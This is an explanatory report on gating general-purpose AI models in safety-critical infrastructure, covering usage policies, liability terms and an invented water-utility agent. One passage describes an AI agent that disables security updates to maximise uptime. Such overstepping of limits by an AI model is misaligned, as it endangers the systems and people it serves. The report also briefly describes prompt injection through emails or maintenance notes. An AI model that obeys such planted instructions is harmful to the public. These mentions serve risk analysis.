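# General-purpose AI models in safety-critical uses: restrictions, responsibility, testing and verification

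## Which uses are safety-critical, and who is involved

A general-purpose AI model is one that a company trains and sells for many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text, code or commands in response to written input. A use is safety-critical if a wrong or missing output can lead to death, injury or the loss of an essential service, such as drinking water or electricity.

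In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". An agent is a program in which a model plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software. The agencies give no figure for this use. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out using an agent to run a town's pumps.

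Developers, the organisations that use their models, and governments all attach extra conditions to safety-critical uses. Many of these rules rely on the label "high-risk", which the EU's AI Act and a developer's policy may define differently. Whether a use is safety-critical, as defined above, depends only on the harm an error can cause.

### Three groups of use

In water infrastructure, pumps lift treated water into tanks that keep the pipes under pressure, and an operator or a control system decides when each pump runs. A column in Water Online (2025) describes how AI forecasts of demand, based on weather, customer use and reservoir levels, let utilities fine-tune pumps and treatment plants. A poor pump schedule wastes electricity, and a very poor one empties a tank, which lowers the pressure so that dirty water can enter through leaks.

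A typical candidate use in emergency response is sorting calls by urgency. A model receives the transcript of each call and assigns a priority, and dispatchers send ambulances in that order. If the model ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, the caller waits too long, and the control panel does not show the error. Outages matter too, because calls keep arriving while the software is down.

Operational decisions are choices about what an organisation should do next in a partly new situation. A grid operator with a failing power line may ask a model which circuits to disconnect, and a military staff may ask it to recommend a course of action. Such requests often come when time is short, and there may be no earlier case to check the answer against.

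Within each group, an important distinction is whether the model advises or acts. In decision support, the model recommends and a person decides. In direct control, equipment acts on the model's output without a person's approval. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, makes nearly the same distinction. Operators can put a "passive" system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. An "active" system influences control directly, so a problem can grow before operators notice it.

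The line between advice and direct control is less clear in practice. If call-sorting software only "recommends" an order but also displays the calls in that order, a call at the bottom of the screen waits even though no dispatcher decided that it should. A useful test is whether the output changes anything in the world when nobody responds to it. If it does, the system has at least some direct control, however its supplier describes it.

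### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. CISA and its partners use a definition that covers building management, fire control and the devices that lock and unlock doors, as well as industrial control systems. At a waterworks, the central device is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs pumps and valves.

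By early August 2026, intruders had attacked water systems in at least seven US states by reaching the systems' controllers over the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). Operators lost monitoring or control, and in some cases water operations degraded. Like the intruders, an AI system that sends settings to a controller needs a connection to it.

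Plants therefore keep this equipment apart from their office computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its 2023 guide to the subject that corporate networks typically permit email, internet access and remote access, which operational networks do not. Many engineers organise the separation with the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of industry and Purdue University developed in the 1990s. It sorts an organisation's systems into levels, from the machinery at level 0 to the corporate network at level 5.

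| Level | What belongs there | At a water utility | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Flow meters, pump motors, chlorine sensors | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
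| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | The control screen of the treatment works | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, and its stored data | Records from all the pumping stations | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business and corporate networks | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant data together with office data |

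According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3. It learns from past sensor data to forecast a quantity or flag a fault. Large language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This is an expert description rather than a count of installations, and the agencies' table mixes established uses with potential ones.

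Suppliers are already offering products that don't fit this arrangement. In October 2026 the water-software company Xylem Vue promoted agents with a software layer that controls the model's access to a utility's operational systems, in Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and not evidence that it works safely, but it shows that the market is moving toward such products.

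The levels are also an incomplete guide to risk, because they describe where software runs and not where its outputs are used. NIST recommends firewall rules that prevent level 4 devices from communicating directly with devices at levels 2, 1 or 0, but a model's output can still reach those devices through an intermediate server at level 3. It can also reach them without a network if an engineer asks a chatbot on an office laptop for a dosing value and types the answer into the control screen.

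### An invented example: the water utility

The following example is an invention, and so are its numbers. Later sections return to it.

A water utility that supplies a medium-sized town buys a control product from an integrator, a company that builds AI models into products for others. The core of the product is a large language model that runs on its developer's remote servers. Every few minutes, the product sends the model the tank levels, water flows, electricity price and chlorine readings. The resulting AI agent changes pump and chlorine-dosing settings 100 times a day. This is direct control, because the controllers carry out each change without anyone's approval. The model is outside the plant's network, but a server at level 3 passes on its commands, which take effect at levels 1 and 0.

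Most of these changes are small and harmless, but some combinations can do harm. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, too much can make people ill, and a pump that stays off for too long drains the tank. The agent makes 100 changes a day, so if one in a thousand were wrong, the utility would see a wrong setting about every ten days. Whether a wrong setting hurt anyone would depend on how large the error was, how long it lasted and what other safeguards there were between the setting and the tap. If the agent were used only for decision support, an operator would have to approve each change, which at two minutes each would take three hours and twenty minutes a day.

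### How a general-purpose model differs from a certified component

The same utility probably owns a high-level switch, a device that stops a pump when the tank is full. The manufacturer specifies the switch's one function and the conditions under which it works, and an assessor can test it against that specification. No comparable specification exists for a model that the developer also sells for writing letters and debugging software. The developer cannot test the model for every plant where a customer might install it. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of operational technology. They add that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing.

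Language models can also respond differently to the same input, because engineers usually build some randomness into them. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for NIST, lists deterministic behaviour among the stringent requirements of critical infrastructure, along with fail-safe operation and graceful degradation. An integrator can often reduce the randomness, which helps testing by making outputs more repeatable, but repeatable outputs can still be wrong.

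A wrong answer from a model may look exactly like a right one. A broken sensor can often be spotted because its reading is frozen or physically impossible, but a language model can hallucinate, producing a false figure with a fluent justification. For this reason, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Which decisions this covers is open to argument. The invented utility could argue that a routine dosing change is an ordinary operating decision, and that safety decisions are left to devices such as the high-level switch. But a large enough dosing error would still harm people.

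Attackers can also manipulate a model through its input. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the utility, an attacker could hide instructions in a maintenance note. The high-level switch cannot be manipulated this way because it responds only to the water level.

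An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The same agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require restarts. Andy Bochman of the consultancy West Yost makes it a central point in the firm's *Position Papers* that generative AI can cause harm while following its instructions exactly and using authorised access. Security measures that look for intruders would be unlikely to detect such harm.

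Two further differences come from the way companies sell these models. A developer can replace or withdraw the version behind a product name, so the utility may have tested a model it no longer uses. The model also often runs on remote servers, which makes the plant dependent on a connection. NIST notes that cloud services may bring additional availability problems for operational technology, which is sensitive to performance and connection faults. The hypothetical utility could easily tolerate a delay of a few seconds, but a day-long outage would be a serious problem. A controller that must close a valve within milliseconds could not wait for a remote model.

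Some of these weaknesses are older than language models. Infrastructure engineers have used machine learning for many years, as CISA and its partners point out, and predictive models are also hard to explain and lose accuracy when conditions differ from their training data. But a model that forecasts tomorrow's water demand has one task, and the utility can measure its error every day. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and takes instructions in ordinary language, which makes its failures harder to list in advance.

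### From developer to deploying organisation

Three parties are involved when the water utility uses a general-purpose model. The developer trains the model and offers access to it. The integrator builds it into a product or control system. The deploying organisation, here the utility, uses that system in its operations. EU law calls this organisation the deployer. Often other parties are involved too, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a contractor that runs the control system day to day.

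The developer knows the most about the model. It has the training methods and test results, and it can retrain the model, add filters or cut off a customer's access. But it knows little about the plant where the model is used. Unless the integrator tells it, the developer may struggle to tell whether a request to raise a chlorine dose comes from a live waterworks, a simulation or a student's homework.

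The integrator sees the connection between the two. It writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which commands the agent may send, and can limit those commands in its own software. It can usually log every exchange. It normally cannot inspect the model's training, and it may learn of a new version only when the developer announces it.

The utility sees the pumps, the alarms and the customers' complaints, and only it can hire an operator, keep a spare pump or switch the product off. But it often can't see what is in the software. Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI, and CISA and its partners advise owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose it. Many owners lack a full list of even their ordinary devices. In a 2026 Honeywell Technologies survey of 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure, 21 percent reported a complete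 inventory of what was on their networks, according to Help Net Security.

Staffing makes this worse for small utilities. Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, said in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) that these utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. Such a utility will probably depend on the integrator to report how the integrator's own product is performing.

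Official lists of responsibilities do not always match what each party can do. In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a framework that assigns voluntary responsibilities to five roles (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* lists them as cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. Integrators are not listed separately, although they decide which commands reach the equipment. According to WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, owners and operators have the responsibility to "drive responsible model and system design". A large utility can press for that when it negotiates a purchase, but one with two technicians can do little more than choose between finished products.

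### Forms of gating

Gating means any rule or procedure that restricts how a model is used. The simplest form is prohibition. A developer could forbid customers to let its model control water treatment, or a government could forbid it by law. The developer can enforce its prohibition only if it finds out what the customer is doing.

More often the party that sets the rule allows the use on conditions. The developer might permit the invented utility's agent if a qualified person reviews each change, or if the plant can return to manual operation. The utility then decides for itself whether it meets the conditions. Under case-by-case approval, the utility would have to describe its plans to the developer or a regulator and wait for them to decide. The approver can then examine the actual plant, but each additional application requires more time and expert staff.

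When a test is required, permission to use an AI system depends on the result. CISA and its partners describe a fictional operator considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator wants 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and it requires that false alarms be "rare". Because "rare" is not given a number, two engineers could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the system had passed.

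The last form, transfer of responsibility by contract, does not restrict the use but determines who must provide the safeguards or bear the loss. A developer's or integrator's terms may make the customer responsible for backup systems and human oversight. Under such a clause, the invented utility would be responsible for having manual pump controls and an operator on the night shift, and the seller would not have to check that it had either.

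## What developers' usage policies allow, restrict and forbid

A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may and may not do with its models. Customers must accept the policy to get access, and the developer can cut off those who break it. The policy is good evidence of what the developer has promised to allow and forbid, but not of what customers do. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both rewrote their policies in autumn 2026. Their new rules differ sharply on whether an AI agent may run a waterworks.

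### From approving applications to monitoring them

OpenAI once reviewed customers' applications before they went into use. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that the company added "detailed case-by-case requirements" in March 2021. In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised its rules into a procedure called "App Review", which it dropped in two steps later that year. From 25 October, customers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for approval, as long as they complied with the policies. From 9 November they no longer had to register applications. OpenAI wrote that it would instead monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

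In the invented water utility example, OpenAI's old procedure would presumably have required the integrator to describe its product before selling it, and a reviewer could have asked who watches the pumps at night. Since November 2022 integrators have been able to start without registering their products, so OpenAI lost its register of what customers were building. Monitoring may let OpenAI see the tank levels and chlorine readings that the product sends to the model. But those messages don't normally include information about the night operator, the manual pump controls or the limits programmed into the controllers.

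The change also helped customers, who could launch products without delay, and OpenAI, which no longer needed a reviewer for every new application. Monitoring continues after launch, whereas a reviewer who approves a plan doesn't see the changes an integrator makes later. Monitoring works best when the violation is visible in the text, such as a request for malware, and works badly when the problem is a missing safety device. It is hard to judge how much protection the old review offered, because the changelog gives no figures for applications that OpenAI refused or sent back.

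Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, kept a form of advance approval for longer. Its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a copy from November 2024, forbade customers to use the service for purposes other than those they had identified when requesting it. For example, a utility that had requested the service to summarise maintenance reports would have broken the code by using it to control pumps. The broader code that Microsoft issued in 2025 has no such clause, although customers must still register for services it classes as "Limited Access".

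OpenAI now requires advance approval again in a few areas. Its new policy forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. Companies also need approval to give third parties direct access to its models, but not to build the models into an application, so the integrator in the water example does not need approval.

### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

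OpenAI announced its new policy on 21 October 2026, and it takes effect on 20 November. The most important rule for safety-critical uses forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It covers actions, decisions, transactions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, medicine, essential government services and product safety components. OpenAI doesn't define "product safety components", but a car's brake controller would presumably be one.

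The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), forbade automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. It named the same areas but did not explain what made a decision high-stakes. The word "actions" in the new version prevents an integrator from arguing that an agent which adjusts a pump every few minutes is exempt because it doesn't make decisions in the way a bank decides on a loan. OpenAI also introduces the new list of areas with "such as", so the rule can cover uses in areas that are not listed.

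OpenAI's new wording doesn't specify who must carry out the review, what the reviewer must know, how long a proper review takes, or whether the review must come before the action. The natural reading is that it must come before, because a person who finds a wrong chlorine dose in a log can't take back the water that has already left the plant. But a utility could claim to comply by having its operator review the agent's actions at the end of every shift.

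The word "materially" causes a different problem. Raising the chlorine dose by 1 percent has no material effect on anyone, but if the agent did so 100 times in a row, the dose would be 2.7 times as high as at the start. A utility that judged each change separately might conclude that none needed review. Considering the agent's work as a whole seems closer to the purpose of the rule, and would lead the utility to conclude that review was needed.

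OpenAI may also grant case-by-case exceptions for uses it considers beneficial to society. It looks at factors such as the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it may require written terms. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The water utility could apply for permission to run its agent without review of each change, and OpenAI would then have a reason to ask about dose limits and night staff. OpenAI therefore still approves some uses individually, but only for customers who know they need approval. The policy does not set a timetable for these requests or define an adequate safeguard.

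OpenAI's main example of an exception is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Even under such an exception, people must remain accountable for high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. Its principles for national security partnerships require "appropriate human judgment and accountability". This is arguably looser than requiring human review of each action, because a commander who sets a system's rules in advance has exercised judgement even if nobody reviews the individual outputs.

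### Anthropic's rules for physical equipment

Anthropic's first requirements for uses it calls high-risk dealt mainly with advice. They formed part of its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, and Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* explained them using healthcare decisions and legal guidance as examples. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. They would probably not have applied to a control product that an integrator sold to a utility.

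The next version has no such limit. It takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, which quotes Anthropic as having added controls for uses in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* calls these "High-risk Physical Actions". The rules apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval, if the hardware or linked equipment can do any of the following:

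- move through shared space, as a vehicle, drone or mobile robot does where people may be present
- apply force that could injure someone, as presses, hoists and doors can
- control hazardous energy or materials, such as high voltage or the release and mixing of dangerous chemicals
- act on the human body, for example by adjusting the dose of a drug
- control safety systems, including alarms, emergency shutoffs and fire suppression
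- run industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public, including indirect harm such as food poisoning

Anthropic permits such uses on three conditions. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's services fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state, in which it can wait without causing harm. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, must enforce any operating limits on quantities such as dose, pressure and speed. These conditions apply in addition to the law and don't replace the certification of vehicles, medical devices or machinery.

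For engineers, these are much more concrete than a general requirement of oversight, but the wording has gaps. The person need only be able to observe the equipment, so a utility could argue that it complies if its only night operator is repairing a pump elsewhere and carries a tablet with the control screen. The phrase "any operating limits" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the utility must set a maximum chlorine dose, or only that the controller must enforce one if the utility has set it. The stricter reading fits better with the condition's title, which includes the words "independent safety limits".

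Anthropic excludes four kinds of physical use:

- household devices that stay within the manufacturer's limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience
- plans, code or commands that a qualified person reviews before equipment carries them out
- monitoring without control
- laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments

In August 2026 Anthropic opened its *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, which offers laboratories and manufacturers a shared specification for AI agents that operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. The last exclusion would probably cover much of the microscope work, but a robotic arm near people would have to meet the conditions.

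One sentence in Anthropic's policy could be read as a ban on the water agent, but a narrower reading is more plausible. After listing physical actions, Anthropic reminds users that its universal standards "prohibit actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance". Taken literally, that would include running a pump at a waterworks. However, the standard on infrastructure, titled "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure", covers only destruction, disruption, unauthorised access and interference with military bases. Anthropic also writes that its rules do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry. A cautious utility would still want Anthropic to confirm the narrower reading in writing.

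Anthropic's policy binds all "users", which include the businesses that build on its models, the customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, and the end users of products that contain it. The integrator and the utility must therefore both comply, but Anthropic does not specify which of them must do what. The integrator might assume that the utility will program the dose limit into its controllers, while the utility assumes that the product came with the limit.

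If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or throttle, suspend or end the customer's access. Suspending a waterworks' access would have the same immediate effect as an outage, because the agent would stop sending commands. The condition about lost connections therefore also protects the town during a suspension. Suspension would be most dangerous at a plant that had ignored this condition, and ignoring it would give Anthropic good reason to suspend the plant's access.

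### The policies applied to three cases

The water-utility agent changes pump and chlorine settings without anyone's approval. OpenAI's rule probably forbids this, because the agent automates actions that affect people's safety in critical infrastructure. The utility would need human review or an exception. Under Anthropic's rules, the agent falls under two of the six kinds of physical action, because it dispenses a hazardous chemical and runs an industrial process that could injure the public. It is permitted if it meets the three conditions. OpenAI relies on a person to check what the agent does, while Anthropic relies on a person who can stop it and on limits that the model can't change.

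If the utility had an operator approve every change, it would meet OpenAI's requirement, provided the operator really looks at the settings. Anthropic's rules for physical actions would no longer apply, since they cover only hardware that acts without human approval, so the rules would no longer require a controller to enforce the dose limit. But an operator who clicks "approve" 100 times a day may well miss a wrong dose, and that is when a limit in the controller would be most useful. Anthropic's exclusion for reviewed commands requires a *qualified* person, but the sentence that defines the scope of the rules mentions only "human approval". A utility with an unqualified reviewer could therefore argue that the rules don't apply to it.

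The policies treat emergency-call sorting differently. OpenAI's terms require a person to review the decisions of a system that sets the order of ambulances, because they materially affect callers' safety and access to an essential service. It isn't clear whether a dispatcher who follows a list the software has already sorted counts as reviewing its order. Anthropic covers medical calls more explicitly. One of the 11 areas on its list of "High-risk AI Recommendations" includes setting triage or waitlist priority. A qualified person with authority to change each recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it.

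The ambulance service must also tell callers clearly that AI helped to produce the decision. Anthropic makes no exception for emergencies. The service could perhaps use a recorded announcement, but it would have to weigh this against the seconds lost at the start of every call. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. The waiver does not cover moving a caller up the queue, which would also push other callers down.

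The same telephone line receives calls about fires and burglaries. Fire calls aren't healthcare, and the closest of Anthropic's other areas is eligibility for essential services, which doesn't obviously include the order in which fire engines are sent out. The policy might forbid the use entirely for burglary calls, because Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to suggest law enforcement decisions, including decisions to investigate. The same product could therefore require human review for a heart attack, not be clearly covered by any of these rules for a fire, and be prohibited for a burglary.

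Neither company's rules for this kind of advice cover outages. Anthropic requires a safe state when equipment loses its connection, but it sets no similar condition for recommendations. A dispatch centre would not violate Anthropic's policy merely because it could not sort calls by hand after the model failed.

The grid operator who asks a model which circuits to disconnect faces the fewest restrictions. OpenAI's requirement of human review appears to be met, because the operator makes the decision. Anthropic's list of recommendations that need a qualified reviewer covers advice to individuals, such as advice on a tax return, and decisions about them. The company expressly excludes business operations that do neither, so advice on cutting power to a whole district would not need such a reviewer. Anthropic's rules for equipment do not apply either, because a person approves the switching.

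This result has a reasonable defence. Anthropic wrote the requirements to protect individuals, who may be unable to judge the advice they receive, whereas a grid operator is a trained professional with other sources of information. The defence is weaker when a line is failing and the operator has two minutes to choose, because the operator may then have little more to go on than the model's answer.

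### Testing, and the terms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a formal test before use. Anthropic comes closer, writing that customers who connect its models to hardware "should assess and understand" what could go wrong, whom it could affect and how much control they would keep, including under prompt injection. But "should" is weaker than the "must" the company uses for its conditions, and customers don't have to record the assessment, run a trial or reach a particular score.

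Large cloud companies that sell access to models are stricter on this point. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (April 2025) requires customers to test all their applications "thoroughly, continuously". Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2025), requires customers who make "consequential decisions" with AI to evaluate the risks and implement appropriate oversight and testing. Such decisions include those that affect a person's health or safety. Neither company sets a pass mark or specifies a test method. A utility could count an afternoon of running the water agent on a simulator as a test, though under Microsoft's requirement for continuous testing it would have to keep testing.

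Google's policy is the least useful guide for infrastructure. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires a person to supervise automated decisions that do material harm to someone's rights in "high-risk domains". The examples include employment, healthcare and housing but not water, electricity or emergency services. An older version, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also covered decisions that affect "well-being", which could more easily have included the safety of tap water. The newer policy applies to Google products that refer to it, and business customers may have further terms.

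| Company and version | Uses with extra conditions | Role of people | Testing by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | High-stakes actions in areas such as critical infrastructure | Human review | Not required |
| Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | Recommendations about individuals in 11 areas; six kinds of physical action without human approval | Qualified review of recommendations; ability to observe and stop equipment | Customers should assess possible outcomes; no test required |
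| Microsoft, April 2025 | All applications, with a specific ban on unsupervised uses that may cause physical harm | Appropriate oversight; controls to monitor autonomous systems and intervene | Thorough and continuous |
| AWS, January 2025 | Consequential decisions, including those that affect health or safety | Appropriate oversight | Required, with a risk evaluation |
| Google, December 2024 | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains | Human supervision | Not required |

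These differences can change the requirements for the same product. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't require testing for the grid adviser, but if the integrator buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, Microsoft's code requires continuous testing. Microsoft's code also requires users of systems that act with little or no human intervention to have controls to detect anomalies, to intervene when appropriate, and to warn of failures and remedy them. This would apply to the water agent, but it doesn't require limits that work independently of the model, so Anthropic's rules remain stricter on that point.

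A customer can also fall under two policies at once. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider, and AWS applies its own to the third-party models it offers. Automated systems on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for many of these models, may check for violations of both policies, according to the AWS security blog. A utility that runs Claude on Bedrock would therefore need the stop control and independent limits that Anthropic requires, as well as the testing that AWS requires.

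Of the five policies in the table, only AWS's expressly requires customers to provide information about their intended uses and compliance on request. This gives AWS part of what OpenAI gave up when it ended registration, because AWS can ask about the operator and the manual controls, which don't appear in the messages to a model. However, the policy doesn't commit AWS to asking about any particular kind of use.

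### Models that customers can download

All of this assumes that the model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can run a copy. The developer sets conditions through a licence. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, forbade using them to operate critical infrastructure. Meta has written separate terms for different releases, so an integrator has to check the licence that came with its copy.

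This was stricter on paper than OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, since human review did not make the use acceptable, but it is much harder to enforce. If the water utility ran a downloaded model on its own server, Meta would not see the tank levels or commands, and it could not throttle or suspend the agent. It would have to learn of the violation some other way, such as from an advertisement, a former employee or an accident report. It could then terminate the licence and sue, but in the meantime the model would stay on the server and keep controlling the pumps.

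Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and copies of the weights retain that training. But someone with a copy can retrain the model to remove the refusals. Even with the refusals intact, a model can't easily distinguish a live waterworks from a simulation.

A licence still has some influence on companies with a reputation and assets to lose. An integrator that sells openly to utilities would find it awkward to tell a customer's lawyers that its product violates the licence of the model it uses. A licence has the least effect on a small utility or contractor that builds its own tool without disclosing it.

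A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can restore some of the missing control. The AWS policy covers third-party models in its AI services, and AWS can investigate customers who use them there. A local copy has advantages for a utility whose plant must run every day, because it keeps working when the internet connection fails and no developer can suddenly replace or withdraw it. But no outside company can see how the utility uses that copy or switch it off.

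## Contract terms: who answers for a failure

The contract between the developer and its customer determines who pays if something goes wrong. Businesses that buy access to Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a standard contract that incorporates the usage policy. Large customers can sometimes negotiate different terms, but a small company like the integrator in the water example would probably have to accept the standard ones.

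### Anthropic's terms for businesses

Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before it uses or shares them. Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements from the model without checking them independently. These duties are harder to apply to an agent that changes pump and chlorine settings 100 times a day than to a report that an engineer reads before sending, because nobody evaluates each of the agent's outputs before the equipment acts on it. The integrator would have to argue that testing the agent in advance counted as evaluating its outputs.

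The contract contains almost no warranties, which are promises about a product that the buyer can enforce. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and "as available", disclaims fitness for any particular purpose, and does not promise accurate outputs or uninterrupted service. A wrong chlorine setting is therefore not in itself a breach of contract. The utility's high-level switch, by contrast, has a specification, so the utility could show that a faulty switch did not meet it.

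Contracts for online services often include a service level, which is a promise that the service will work for a certain share of the time. Anthropic's standard terms don't include one. They also don't require Anthropic to announce when it replaces or withdraws a model, although separate documents, such as its service-specific terms, could require this. Most changes to the contract itself take effect only after 30 days. For a utility's engineers, for example, 30 days' warning of a new model would be more useful, because they could test it on a simulator first.

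Anthropic may suspend a customer's access for suspected violations of the usage policy or for reasons outside the customer's control, such as an attack on the service, a material rise in the cost of providing it, or the loss of a supplier that Anthropic depends on. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but not necessarily in advance, and it accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

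For most other losses, the contract caps each party's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies even to negligence and product liability, as far as the law allows. The contract also rules out compensation for consequential losses (knock-on effects such as lost production). Lawyers could dispute whether a town's medical bills are consequential losses.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs if an outsider sues it. Anthropic indemnifies paying customers only against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that Claude copied someone's code. Customers indemnify Anthropic against claims related to the data they provide or to uses that violate the usage policy. The 12-month cap does not apply to these indemnities. If a sick resident sued, Anthropic therefore wouldn't cover the integrator's costs, but the integrator might have to cover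 Anthropic's without any limit. This duty shrinks or disappears if the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract, but that list does not include ordinary carelessness.

Like AWS's policy, the contract requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service, but it does not require Anthropic to make any.

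Individual users have weaker protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap the company's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Users must also indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from any use of the service, even use that follows the rules. These terms would apply to a technician who used a personal Claude account to get a dosing value.

### The older "high-risk activities" clause

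Licences for ordinary software have long included a "high-risk activities" clause. In a typical one, the seller warns that it did not design the product for nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life support or similar uses in which a failure could kill. Some clauses forbid such uses, and others only disclaim responsibility for them. Under either kind, a buyer could hardly claim that the seller had encouraged such a use.

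Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure with Llama 4 closely resembles the older clause. Anthropic keeps the broad disclaimer, but its usage policy sets conditions on many hazardous uses instead of banning them all. This helps a careful utility, which may use the model and can read what it must provide. It might also make it harder for Anthropic to argue after an accident that it never expected the model to be used in a place such as a waterworks. A seller that had banned every dangerous use could argue this, but Anthropic's published rules for hazardous equipment clearly show that it expected some customers to connect the model to such equipment.

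### A failure at the water utility

Suppose the utility pays the integrator $120,000 a year, and the integrator pays the developer $40,000. The figures are invented. The developer uses Anthropic's standard terms, and the integrator has copied them into its own contract with the utility.

The utility has programmed a maximum chlorine dose into its controllers, but no minimum. After heavy rain muddies the source water, the agent sets the dose too low and keeps it there all night. Several hundred people fall ill. The utility spends $600,000 on flushing pipes, testing and bottled water, and a court orders it to pay residents $2.4 million, for a total loss of $3 million.

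The utility can recover at most $120,000 from the integrator, which can recover at most $40,000 from the developer. If both claims succeed up to the cap, the loss falls as follows:

| Party | Amount paid | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $40,000 | 1.3% |
| Integrator | $80,000, after the developer's payment | 2.7% |
| Utility | $2,880,000 | 96% |

The utility could easily end up paying everything. It bought the product "as is", so it may be unable to show that the integrator broke any promise. The residents' claims may also count as consequential losses. A publicly owned utility would probably raise the money through water bills, so the people who fell ill would help pay for their own compensation.

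Residents could also sue the developer, and the caps would not bind them because they never signed these contracts. If a court ordered the developer to pay $1 million, the developer would ask the integrator to indemnify it. The developer could argue that the missing minimum dose violated the usage policy, or that the claim related to the chlorine readings the integrator had supplied. The integrator could reply that the policy requires controllers to enforce only the limits the utility has set. If the integrator lost, it would owe 25 times what it pays the developer in a year, plus legal costs. That might bankrupt a small company, and unless an insurer covered the award, the developer would have to pay most of it.

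The standard terms favor the developer even more if the service stops. If the developer suspends access because of an attack on its servers, and the pumps stay off and the tank drains, the developer owes the integrator nothing. The standard terms also don't require the developer to investigate why its model chose a harmful dose, or to retrain the model before the same thing happens at another waterworks.

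### Should the customer carry the risk?

The argument for holding the customer responsible is that the customer knows the plant. A utility that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to set a minimum dose, maintain the manual controls and put an operator on the night shift. If the developer had to cover a $3 million accident in return for $40,000 a year, it would probably charge far more or refuse to serve waterworks.

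The argument against making the customer liable is that the customer can neither inspect the model nor fix it. Liability encourages care only in someone who can prevent the harm. The developer could retrain the model, but it has little money at stake under the contract.

It makes sense to hold customers responsible for redundancy, since a plant needs dose limits and manual controls whichever model it uses. It makes much less sense to hold them responsible when a failure begins with an unannounced change to the model, because only the developer could have warned them. Anthropic's standard terms treat the two cases alike. A better contract would require the developer to announce each change and keep the old version running while customers test the new one.

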